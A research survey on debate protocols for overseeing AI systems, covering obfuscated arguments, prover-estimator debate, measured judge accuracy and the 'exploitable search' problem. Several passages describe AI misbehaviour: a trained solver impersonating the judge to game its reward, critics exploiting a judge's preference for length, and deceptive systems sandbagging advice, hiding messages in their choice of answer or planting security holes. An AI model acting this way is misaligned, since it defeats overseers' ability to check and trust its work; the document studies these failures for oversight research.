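Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but finding its factors is infeasible. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which one without learning where a factor lies. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he chose, and he has to guess again.

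This example shows a limit of prefix questions. Correct verdicts about the leading bits of a factor would reveal it, but if neither debater can find a factor, both may be unable to tell which verdict is right, and the debate cannot provide knowledge that neither has.

Obfuscated arguments don't depend on special facts about numbers. Suppose that Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks some statement A that Bob can't settle, and makes two claims:

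- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false, and otherwise it is the first. Alice can defend each claim with two more. To support A, she picks another unsettled statement B, and claims that B implies A and that "B implies A" implies A. If A is true, both new claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, depending on B. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 claims at the bottom and only one of them is false, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly miss it.

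According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, arguments of this kind emerged naturally in earlier experiments. They are especially dangerous when a debater defends a false "no" in a prefix debate. Alice can divide a billion possible plans into groups and claim that no group contains an acceptable one. Bob may have good general reasons to think an acceptable plan exists, but he can't say which group Alice is wrong about unless he can name such a plan.

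### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that Bob can win without finding the flaw. Alice is the prover, who breaks claims into smaller ones, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each claim is to be true. In outline, the debate works as follows:

1. Alice states an answer, and Bob gives a probability for the claim under debate.
2. Alice supports the claim with several subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for these.
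3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.
5. Human judgement settles the last claim. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

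Alice also earns or loses points when Bob's probabilities in one round don't fit those in the round before. The stakes grow with each round, so an honest Alice who loses points early can win back more than she lost when Bob's errors become apparent.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she supports that subclaim in the same way, his next estimate will probably be off by only one. Hiding the flaw from both debaters therefore no longer helps Alice, because she can't locate it either.

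An honest Alice can also lose. Suppose that a true conclusion depends on 1,000 subclaims that must all be true. Bob can claim that exactly one of them is false and give each a 0.1% chance of being the false one. His estimate for the conclusion is completely wrong, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice gains almost nothing by pointing to any of them.

The protocol therefore needs stable arguments. An argument step is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each of its subclaims has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If the conclusion needs all m subclaims, the union bound gives ρ = m. If it needs only a majority of studies, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is about 4. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026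 version corrects this by using the overall probability for each subclaim.

If Alice has a stable argument and knows whether each part is true, she can do well against any Bob. If her answer is wrong, some Bob can keep her expected reward low even when her argument is unstable. Stability therefore affects how useful the protocol is, but it isn't needed for safety. Buhl and colleagues describe the result for unstable questions as no answer. In a series of debates, this should not count as a verdict for the other side. If Alice fails to establish that no acceptable plan uses new data, it doesn't follow that one does.

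A series of debates faces two further difficulties. First, the number of steps in Bob's strategy includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per step. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so each step must have very few subclaims. Second, the guarantee concerns average performance over a known distribution of questions. In a series, each verdict determines the next question, so a small fraction of questions with wrong verdicts could be the ones that matter.

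### Sampling the weakest points

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues works for every individual question and makes honesty each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. It covers the same stable arguments but replaces Bob's probabilities with random checks. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random to examine further.

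Bob chooses a subclaim using a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the ρ in the definition of stability. To calculate it, he considers every set of subclaims that would overturn the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. He gives each subclaim a weight so that every such set has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That sum is ρ. He then picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims must include one of these sets, so he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

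Suppose that the claim in the earlier example needs the support of most of 99 papers:

- If Alice says that 66 papers support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them for the conclusion to fail. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9, in line with the earlier 1 in 4 chance of catching her.
- If Alice says that 50 papers support it, a single mistake is enough to overturn the conclusion. Each of the 50 has a weight of 1, so ρ = 50. If the limit is 4, Bob objects and Alice loses, even if all 50 papers do support the claim.

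Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers, but he doesn't need to know which ones are misrepresented. Over d levels, this takes about ρᵈ runs, as worked out earlier. For the 66 papers, which form a single level, 17 runs give Bob at least a 99% chance of catching a false conclusion.

The matching lower bound is that a checker needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ human judgements to be right with a probability of at least 1 − δ when every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ. The proof considers how often the checker would consult each judgement at the bottom of the argument. Whichever judgements it tends to consult, there is some set that it rarely consults but that would overturn the conclusion if they were false, so it would usually fail to detect the error. The proof assumes that the judgements at the bottom are all about different questions.

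### One flaw among many pieces

These results apply to an answer that is acceptable only if all m of its pieces are right. One wrong piece overturns the conclusion, so each piece must have weight 1, and the weights sum to m. The claim "all m pieces are right" therefore has sensitivity m. If one piece is wrong and nobody knows which, checking one piece at random finds it with probability 1/m.

For 1,000 pieces, it takes about 4,600 random checks to have a 99% chance of finding the flaw, while checking every piece once takes only 1,000. The lower bound for a checker that is right 99% of the time is 980 judgements, so no method can do much better. Grouping the pieces doesn't help either. If Alice splits 1,024 pieces in half and keeps halving the groups for ten levels, every step has a sensitivity of 2, and these multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

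The same calculation applies to the argument that an answer is acceptable because all m verdicts in the series were right. Some wrong verdicts do no harm, so the answer may be less fragile than if it depended on every verdict. But relying on this requires showing that the other branches also contain acceptable answers, which takes further debates.

If a 1,000-line program fails whenever any line is wrong, a hidden bug is just as hard to find when the debaters discuss the whole program at once. The advantage of whole-answer debate is that it doesn't add a fallible verdict for each line. In both formats, the 1/m figure applies only when Bob has to search blindly. If he can spot the faulty piece, a single debate is enough.

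A more forgiving standard greatly lowers the sensitivity. If a report with 1,000 pieces is acceptable with up to 50 wrong pieces, an unacceptable report has at least 51. The sensitivity is then 1,000/51, or about 20, and a random check of an unacceptable report finds a wrong piece at least 1 time in 20. This standard is reasonable for a literature survey with many separate findings, but poor for a computer program or a contract, where a single error can cause serious harm.

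### Can arguments have error correction?

Two open problems in the UK AI Security Institute's agenda concern this gap between stable arguments and real tasks. The first is that most real computations contain at least one unstable step. For example, a system may have to work out what a vague request means before it weighs many pieces of evidence, and a mistake in that interpretation can ruin everything that follows. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume such steps are known to everyone, which the institute considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. The early choices in a series of prefix debates are unstable steps of this kind. If the researcher wrongly settles on new data, no amount of evidence about how to measure learning will produce an acceptable plan.

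The institute expects accidental mistakes to be less harmful than deliberate ones, because an adversary would place mistakes where they do the most damage. It asks for a formal version of this idea, which might show that less stable arguments are enough for a system that avoids deliberate mistakes.

The other problem is to find an equivalent of error correction. In computing, threshold theorems show how to make an unreliable computation reliable by adding redundancy, if errors are rare enough. The solution to the million-step puzzle used similar redundancy, with several votes on each move. The institute asks whether similar theorems could hold for arguments in ordinary language.

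Supporting each piece with several arguments protects against random errors but can make deliberate flaws harder to find. Suppose that Alice gives three separate arguments for each of her 1,000 pieces, and a piece stands if at least two of them are sound. If each argument has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a given piece fails with a probability of only about 0.03%. But an adversary can spoil the answer by hiding two bad arguments in the same piece. Checking one of the 3,000 arguments at random then finds a flaw with probability 2/3,000, or 1 in 1,500, which is lower than the 1 in 1,000 without the extra arguments.

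The three arguments must also actually be independent. The institute warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by presenting many pieces of evidence that look separate but come from the same source. Three arguments that rely on the same flawed study count as one, and a judge who sees only a short debate about each may have no way to tell that they share it.

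## Measured judge accuracy on free-form answers

The calculations so far assumed error rates such as 10% or 1% per verdict, but nobody appears to have measured how often a judge is wrong about a prefix question. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which language models write their own solutions and argue about them, and a weaker model judges whether the solutions are right. Most of these experiments use programs, puzzles and maths problems, because researchers can compare each verdict with a known answer.

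### When both answers are wrong

In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks*, Elasky and Nakasako (2026) used short programming tasks, checked by automated tests, and ARC-AGI puzzles. In ARC-AGI, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5-nano judged debates by the larger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B. The debaters chose what to argue, and the judge could approve both answers, one or neither.

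The main comparison was between debate and consultancy, in which a model argues for its own answer unopposed. There were seven formats: debate with one or two proposed answers, consultancy with one or two, one or two answers shown without arguments, and the judge working alone. Debate produced less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, about equally accurate ones in four, and more accurate ones in one. Showing the judge only the answers worked at least as well as debate or consultancy in nearly every condition. Seeing a stronger model's answers helped the judge, but the arguments added no measurable benefit.

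The worst results came from coding rounds with two competing GPT-5-mini programs that were both wrong. The judge gave the right verdict in 11% of these rounds after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. Across all two-program coding rounds, it approved 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the programs. Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to the judge seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluding that one of them must be right.

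Rounds with two wrong programs were fairly rare, since both programs were right 82% of the time. In a series of prefix debates, any false "yes" would create a similar situation, because every complete answer a debater could then name is unacceptable and the right verdict is always "no". A judge who tends to approve something would keep extending the wrong prefix and rarely give the "no" verdicts needed to start backtracking. The parallel is loose, because only one debater names an answer in a prefix debate. But debate also did worse than consultancy in five of the eight conditions with a single proposal.

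Debate outperformed consultancy in only one condition, ARC-AGI with a single proposal from GPT-5-mini, when the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and used the one with the highest score. Verdicts were then 80.1% accurate under debate and 75.0% under consultancy. Without this selection, accuracy was 72.6% under debate and 78.0% under consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that debate speeches vary more in quality, so choosing the best one helps more.

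Some of the judge's apparent mistakes in early experiments were errors in the answer key. Of the 1,140 original coding tasks, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Repairing the set raised the judge's measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. Research plans have no automated tests, so the judge's errors on them would be even harder to separate from errors in the key.

### When a critic helps

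Three months later, Elasky and Nakasako, now with Naman Goyal, reported better results with stronger models and harder problems. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, only one model proposes a solution, and the critic is free to agree with it. The paper scores judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each verdict, F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right) with recall (the share of cases deserving that verdict that get it). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect", which penalises a judge who approves everything. If 60.8% of solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

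Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three successful pairings, two things were true:

- The critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution.
- The judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check, and did not merely summarise it.

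Both conditions failed in the other two pairings. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The other, Qwen3-4B, had also judged in the February experiments. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the paper presents the condition as a hypothesis.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This would be useful in a prefix series, where a false "yes" usually does more damage than a false "no".

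In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added maths problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, for a total of eight combinations of task and models. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 by what the judge saw.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
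| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

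Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight because they compare full debate with full consultancy (the solution and its author's defence). Compared with the solution alone, debate clearly helped in only four. In the fifth, with the gpt-oss models on maths, the author's defence lowered the judge's accuracy, and debate only restored it to its level with the solution alone.

The last two columns have similar values in almost every row. In the three successful pairings of the May paper, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. In the theory, by contrast, debate is powerful because many rounds narrow a dispute down to something the judge can check. Perhaps these problems were small enough for a single objection to settle them.

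A commenter objected that macro-F1 rewards a judge for giving a balanced mix of verdicts, even if the verdicts are random. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which debate improved by about 11 points for both pairs of models on the puzzles, by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen models on code, and by 2.5 and 5.0 points in the two successful maths pairings. The gains therefore don't depend on using macro-F1, though some are small.

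The judges also tended to follow the critic when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this gap must come from question difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on hard questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly just accepting the critic's opinion, despite instructions to verify the solution itself. In every pairing, critic and judge came from the same family of models, which may make them prone to the same mistakes.

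### Selecting and training the debaters

All of these debaters were models following written instructions. Training them to win could make them more accurate or merely more persuasive. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and speeches and keeping the ones that did best with the judge. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, for about $500. A weaker model judged the results. The researchers then calculated how often the winning solution would be right, which differs from the judge's accuracy.

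When solutions to coding problems and formal proofs were chosen by the judge's score with no critic, those that won more often were less often right. Adding a critic countered this effect. Adding a reply to the critic improved results further on coding problems and ARC-AGI puzzles but made them worse on proofs. Using the critique that most damaged a solution, instead of a typical one, made no measurable difference. The main results cover only 28 problems, all of which Sonnet usually failed.

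Two critiques of the same program illustrate how much a verdict can depend on one calculation. The program had to find the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. For a star with two arms of one step each, its formula gives 6. The first critique gave 6 as the correct figure, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. The second gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct figure is 5, because the walker takes one step out, one step back and an average of three more to reach the other tip, so the judge was right to reject the program but relied on a false figure to do so.

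In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters on problems like those in a school mathematics competition. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. One model played both solver and critic, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Well before the end of training, nearly all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable, and eventually the solver's answers did too. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. The peaks differ little, but without a critic accuracy later fell, and a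 developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it. They also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was on. This critic learned only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Adding a rebuttal helped only when they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict.

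In a side experiment similar to building an answer in pieces, Kenton and colleagues had the solver, with no critic, write its solutions in short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than before and then dropped quickly. They speculate that keeping to the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. The judge still ruled once on the whole solution, so this wasn't a test of prefix debates.

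### Debaters who try to agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces debate with a discussion in which two expert models look for the point their disagreement depends on, and each may adopt the other's answer. The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two experts had disagreed and exactly one was right. Weak judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after a discussion, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two experts, and 49.2% after a debate with fixed sides.

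Picking one expert's answer at random would be right half the time on these questions, and the debates did no better on average. The higher accuracy of discussion is weak evidence of the judge's ability, because the experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always trusting the better expert would have been right about 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the discussions. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are generally honest. If both experts agreed on a false answer, the judge would almost always accept it.

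With stronger judges, discussion lost its advantage and debate worked slightly better. Human judges may differ from models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The results for models varied by judge. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. If people do benefit from debate where weaker models don't, experiments with model judges may underestimate how much it helps human judges.

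### Long chains of small steps

None of these experiments made one debate depend on the verdict of an earlier one. Evidence about long chains comes from studies without debaters, in which a model carries out many small steps, each using the result of the one before.

The million-move solution of the Towers of Hanoi is the most encouraging result. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated that their model got about one move in 1,000 wrong. They tried 10,000 sampled moves twice, and no move was wrong both times, so the errors looked close to independent and a few votes were enough to remove them. In the full run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, until they discarded overlong and badly formatted replies. They leave open how to extend the method from carrying out a given strategy to steps that need new ideas.

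The same approach fails on a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces on a row must change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave o4-mini the best strategy and had it make each move separately. This failed beyond n = 11, or 143 moves. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and voting on those made the wrong move more likely to be chosen.

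Pushkin and Abbé got as far as n = 13, or 195 moves, by having the model look eight moves ahead when its votes disagreed. A mistake that looks harmless at first may lead to an obvious contradiction later, and the model can then correct the mistake. Prefix debates already provide some of this lookahead, because the debater arguing for yes has to name a complete answer. The hard moves also differed between models, so using several models could help, but in the studies of judges described earlier, different models shared many of their errors.

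Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 words it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of the model's earlier turns. The more errors this record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

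Hiding the earlier turns also reduced the problem, which supports the rule that the judge in a prefix series shouldn't see the earlier debates. The rule can't remove every trace of those debates, because the prefix itself records the earlier verdicts.

These results conflict, and the formula for independent errors fits none of them exactly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". According to the survey, the evidence suggests long runs tend to either go well or derail completely, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

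### Ten verdicts in a row

Suppose that a judge is right 80.1% of the time, as in the ARC-AGI debates with selected speeches, and that an answer depends on ten verdicts that must all be right. With independent errors, the chance of success is

0.801¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or about 11%. It is already down to about a half after three verdicts. At GPT-5.2's 90.4%, ten verdicts would all be right about 36% of the time. A 90% chance of ten right verdicts takes an accuracy of about 99% on each, which is higher than any of the judges in these debate experiments achieved.

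The 11% is only an illustration, because the judges in these studies ruled on whole answers, not prefixes. Judges could be less accurate on prefix questions, where they may have to decide whether any of thousands of possible answers would work after seeing a debate about one of them. But some wrong verdicts in a series do no harm, and if mistakes cluster in a few series, more of the others will have none. The 80.1% also comes from the only one of 16 conditions that favoured debate, and the judge was a small model that newer ones have long since overtaken.

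A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which way the judge errs. In the choice among research plans, three of the six correct verdicts were "yes" and three were "no". A judge who approved everything would get half of them right, but would pick the first alternative at every step and end up with the same plan whatever the researcher had asked for. Predicting the outcome of a series therefore requires two error rates, one for each verdict, and both may change as the prefix grows. The published figures apply most directly to the last debate in a series, which is about one complete answer.

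## Who chooses when several answers are correct

Three of the 64 research plans were acceptable, and a judge who never makes mistakes would approve any of them. In a whole-answer debate, the debater who proposes a plan therefore decides which of the three the researcher gets. That is harmless if the debater has no reason to prefer one. But an AI system with its own aims could choose the plan that serves them, and its opponent would have no error to point out.

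### The exploitable search problem

Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search* (2025). Their main example is a request for advice on which experiments to prioritise. A deceptive system could give sound advice while systematically leaving out things the researchers have overlooked. It could also write working code that makes later attacks easier, or hide information in its wording for later misuse. They are concerned with settings where no single answer can cause a catastrophe but damage can build up over many requests.

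To state the problem formally, let x be a request, y an answer, and R(x, y) a visible score between 0 and 1. The system's average score is close to the best that any efficient system could achieve, and it also has one of two hidden goals:

- It wants to raise a secret score S.
- It wants to encode some extra information z, unrelated to the request, in its choice of y.

Channel capacity measures how many bits of z an answer can carry. If 1,024 answers are equally good, the choice among them can carry up to 10 bits, and 100 such choices can carry up to 1,000. Pfau and Irving ask for a game in which playing close to the best strategy blocks one of these goals and lowers the average visible score by at most a small amount ε. They expect that blocking hidden messages would roughly block the pursuit of secret scores too, because a system can do little else with choices that carry little information.

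A commenter objected that the advice example is just sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing worse than one could. Advice that mentions an overlooked problem is better than advice that doesn't, and a judge comparing the two would prefer it as long as people can recognise the problem once somebody points it out. The commenter worried more about answers that do well on everything people can check but also serve a hidden purpose, such as a program with a subtle security hole. One of the authors replied that research sabotage can go beyond sandbagging in two ways. A system may easily find an answer whose harm is hard to explain to people, and harm may also come from a combination of steps that nobody reviews together.

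### A game that rewards variety

If the system chose at random among the correct answers, it couldn't use the choice for anything. The obvious way to encourage this is to reward randomness directly, but a system can earn such a reward by varying the names of variables in a program and leaving everything that matters unchanged. Pfau and Irving propose a game instead:

1. Bob sees the request and secretly picks a classifier, which is a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
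2. Alice writes an output without seeing the classifier.
3. If the classifier doesn't flag her output, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins if he can write an output that scores about as well and isn't flagged. Otherwise Alice wins.

Bob doesn't need to know Alice's hidden goal, and his label doesn't have to relate to harm. If both players have unlimited computing power and every score is 0 or 1, Bob's best strategy is to pick one correct answer at random and flag everything else. Alice's best strategy is to choose each correct answer equally often. With the three acceptable research plans, she then wins one time in three. If she picked the plan with university records 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, Bob could allow only one of the other two, and she would win one time in ten.

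Choosing evenly among the correct answers doesn't make harmful ones rare. Pfau and Irving begin with the weak goal that at most half of Alice's outputs are bad. They reach it by assuming that every bad output has a good one nearby with a similar score, for example the same program with the security hole removed.

They acknowledge that an ideal reward for randomness would lead to the same even spread. They hope the game will be easier to play well because it can restrict Bob to a small set of classifiers, such as those a short written prompt can define. An output then counts as evil if a language model assigns it a lower probability with Bob's prompt than without it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing from varying the names.

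The same commenter argued that restricting Bob in this way could backfire. Suppose Bob has only two classifiers, one that flags harmful outputs and one that flags harmless ones. If Alice is always harmless, Bob flags harmless outputs and wins by writing a harmful output with a similar score. Alice's best response is to be harmful half the time, even if she would never have been harmful without the game. The commenter saw no way to reduce this to "almost never".

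One author replied that Bob would prefer narrower classifiers, such as a requirement to draw on a particular paper, and that few of these concern safety. A harmless Alice would then mostly have to vary harmless features. An Alice with a secret goal would have to spread her outputs over many goals and could no longer pursue the same one from request to request. Suppose an attack needs five security holes that serve the same purpose, and Alice must spread her outputs evenly over 20 purposes. The chance that all five holes serve the same purpose is (1/20)⁴, or 1 in 160,000. But spreading doesn't help if a single hole is enough. The author accepted that keeping the total probability of harm low requires a much stronger assumption, and doubted that this assumption holds for hidden flaws in code, so the objection stands for high-stakes uses.

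The game also requires Alice to randomise well, which is difficult for language models without help. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies, a game in which any predictable pattern loses money. An opponent fitted to a model's choices gained 16% to 56% over what it would earn against perfect play. When the models had access to a randomiser, the gain was at most 14%. A randomiser is easy to use when there are a few known options, but Alice can't draw evenly from a set of correct answers she can't list.

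### Staying close to what a person would do

The commenter preferred to penalise the system for straying from human behaviour. A person takes over a partly finished output and continues it as effectively and safely as they can. A model learns to imitate these continuations, and the system pays a penalty that depends on how far its own continuations differ from the imitator's. If the system chooses continuation y with probability π(y) and the imitator with probability h(y), the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

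Σ π(y) log₂(π(y)/h(y)),

where the sum runs over all continuations. If people would take some step one time in a million, always taking it costs about 20 bits. Steps that no sensible person would take are therefore expensive, whereas the game treats every kind of variety alike.

Pfau and Irving's side of the discussion was concerned that the method limits the system to roughly human ability and needs a steady supply of new human work, which they don't want to assume for AI systems that do advanced research. They were also concerned that it may be slow to correct a system that starts out malicious. For example, if the first part of a program already imports an insecure package, the person who takes over inherits the flaw.

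The imitator is another weak point. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that a penalty based on a learned imitation can fail even when a penalty based on the real person would work. In unfamiliar situations, a cautious statistical imitator gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and a system trained to maximize reward can exploit them. If the imitator gives the one-in-a-million step a probability of 1 in 100, always taking it incurs a penalty of less than 7 bits. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pessimistic imitator that requests human help when it is uncertain, so that it is very unlikely to overstate the probability of any action, but it may need that help indefinitely.

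### A fixed order leaves nothing to choose

If every verdict is right, the prefix algorithm returns the first acceptable answer in dictionary order, whatever the debaters prefer. The request and the order of the options then determine the answer, so the choice can't carry hidden information. The caffeine researcher always gets published trials, final exam marks and six weeks.

Someone still has to set the order of the options. If each list were reversed, the same procedure would pick university records, final exam marks and one year. An AI system that writes the lists can therefore influence the result before the first debate, unless the researcher shuffles them.

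Wrong verdicts also give the debaters back some control. Some false "no" verdicts still lead to an acceptable plan, so a debater who can cause them at will can choose among all three acceptable plans. The two debaters could do the same without persuading the judge if they both argued for the false "no", since the judge rules only when they disagree. The zero-sum reward discourages this, because either could gain by breaking the agreement.

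Complexity theorists have studied how to stop a powerful helper from choosing the answer. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) introduced proofs in which each input x that has a solution has one designated solution s(x). An honest helper can get the checker to output s(x) with probability at least 2/3. A dishonest helper can make the checker give up, but has at most a 1/3 chance of making it output anything else, and repetition lowers that chance.

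For problems in NP, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a helper can use a polynomial number of rounds to prove that a solution comes first in dictionary order. They also designed a constant-round proof for graph isomorphism, but showed that NP-complete problems probably have no such proof, because it would imply that a series of complexity classes that theorists believe to be distinct are the same. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) covers problems solvable in polynomial time. The helper also runs in polynomial time, and the checker confirms the designated solution much faster than it could find one.

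A single debate can impose a fixed order too. Alice names an answer y and claims that it is the first acceptable one:

R(x, y) = 1, and R(x, y′) = 0 for every y′ that comes before y.

Bob wins by showing that y is unacceptable or by naming an acceptable answer that comes earlier. Under optimal play, Alice can successfully defend only the first acceptable answer, so she has no more choice than in a series of prefix debates. Both formats rely on somebody finding the earlier answers. If Bob misses one, for example, Alice can defend a later answer she prefers.

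### The price of the first answer

Finding the first solution in dictionary order can be much harder than finding any solution at all. For example, suppose F is a formula whose satisfiability is hard to decide, and x₀ is a new variable that comes before the others in the ordering. The formula "x₀ or F" is easy to satisfy, because setting x₀ to 1 makes it true whatever the other values are. But its first solution has x₀ = 0 exactly when F is satisfiable, so finding that solution means deciding whether F is satisfiable.

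Mark Krentel proved a general version of this in 1986, and *Functions Computable with Nonadaptive Queries to NP* (Buhrman, Kadin and Thierauf, 1994) restates the theorem. If a polynomial-time algorithm can compute something with an oracle for problems in NP, such as the length of the shortest travelling salesman tour, then a polynomial-time algorithm can also compute it with a single call to a helper that finds the first satisfying assignment of a formula. Watanabe and Toda later showed that a helper that returns an arbitrary satisfying assignment can't replace this one unless every "no" answer to a problem in NP has a short proof, as every "yes" answer does.

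The theorem concerns a single call. With m + 1 calls, a perfect helper of either kind is enough, because the prefix algorithm can use it as an oracle. The difference matters more for real debaters, who may easily find some acceptable answers but be unable to rule out others. A debater with one good research plan can defend it, but the fixed order also requires correct verdicts on every earlier group of plans.

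Other fixed rules can be harder still. Seinosuke Toda showed that finding the middle satisfying assignment in dictionary order is as hard as problems that involve counting solutions. Finding the first assignment may be easy for simpler kinds of formula. Reith and Vollmer (1998), in *The Complexity of Computing Optimal Assignments of Generalized Propositional Formulae*, found that for each kind in their framework, this task is either solvable in polynomial time or as hard as any problem in OptP, a class of optimisation problems.

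The first answer only has to be acceptable, not good. In dictionary order, a 500-word reply might open with an irrelevant word from early in the alphabet if the judge would tolerate it. Flaws that the judge can't see don't make an answer unacceptable. If a tenth of all acceptable programs contain such a flaw and the order is unrelated to it, the first acceptable program has a 10% chance of containing it. The fixed order stops Alice from seeking out flawed programs, but it makes a sound program no more likely than a random choice would.

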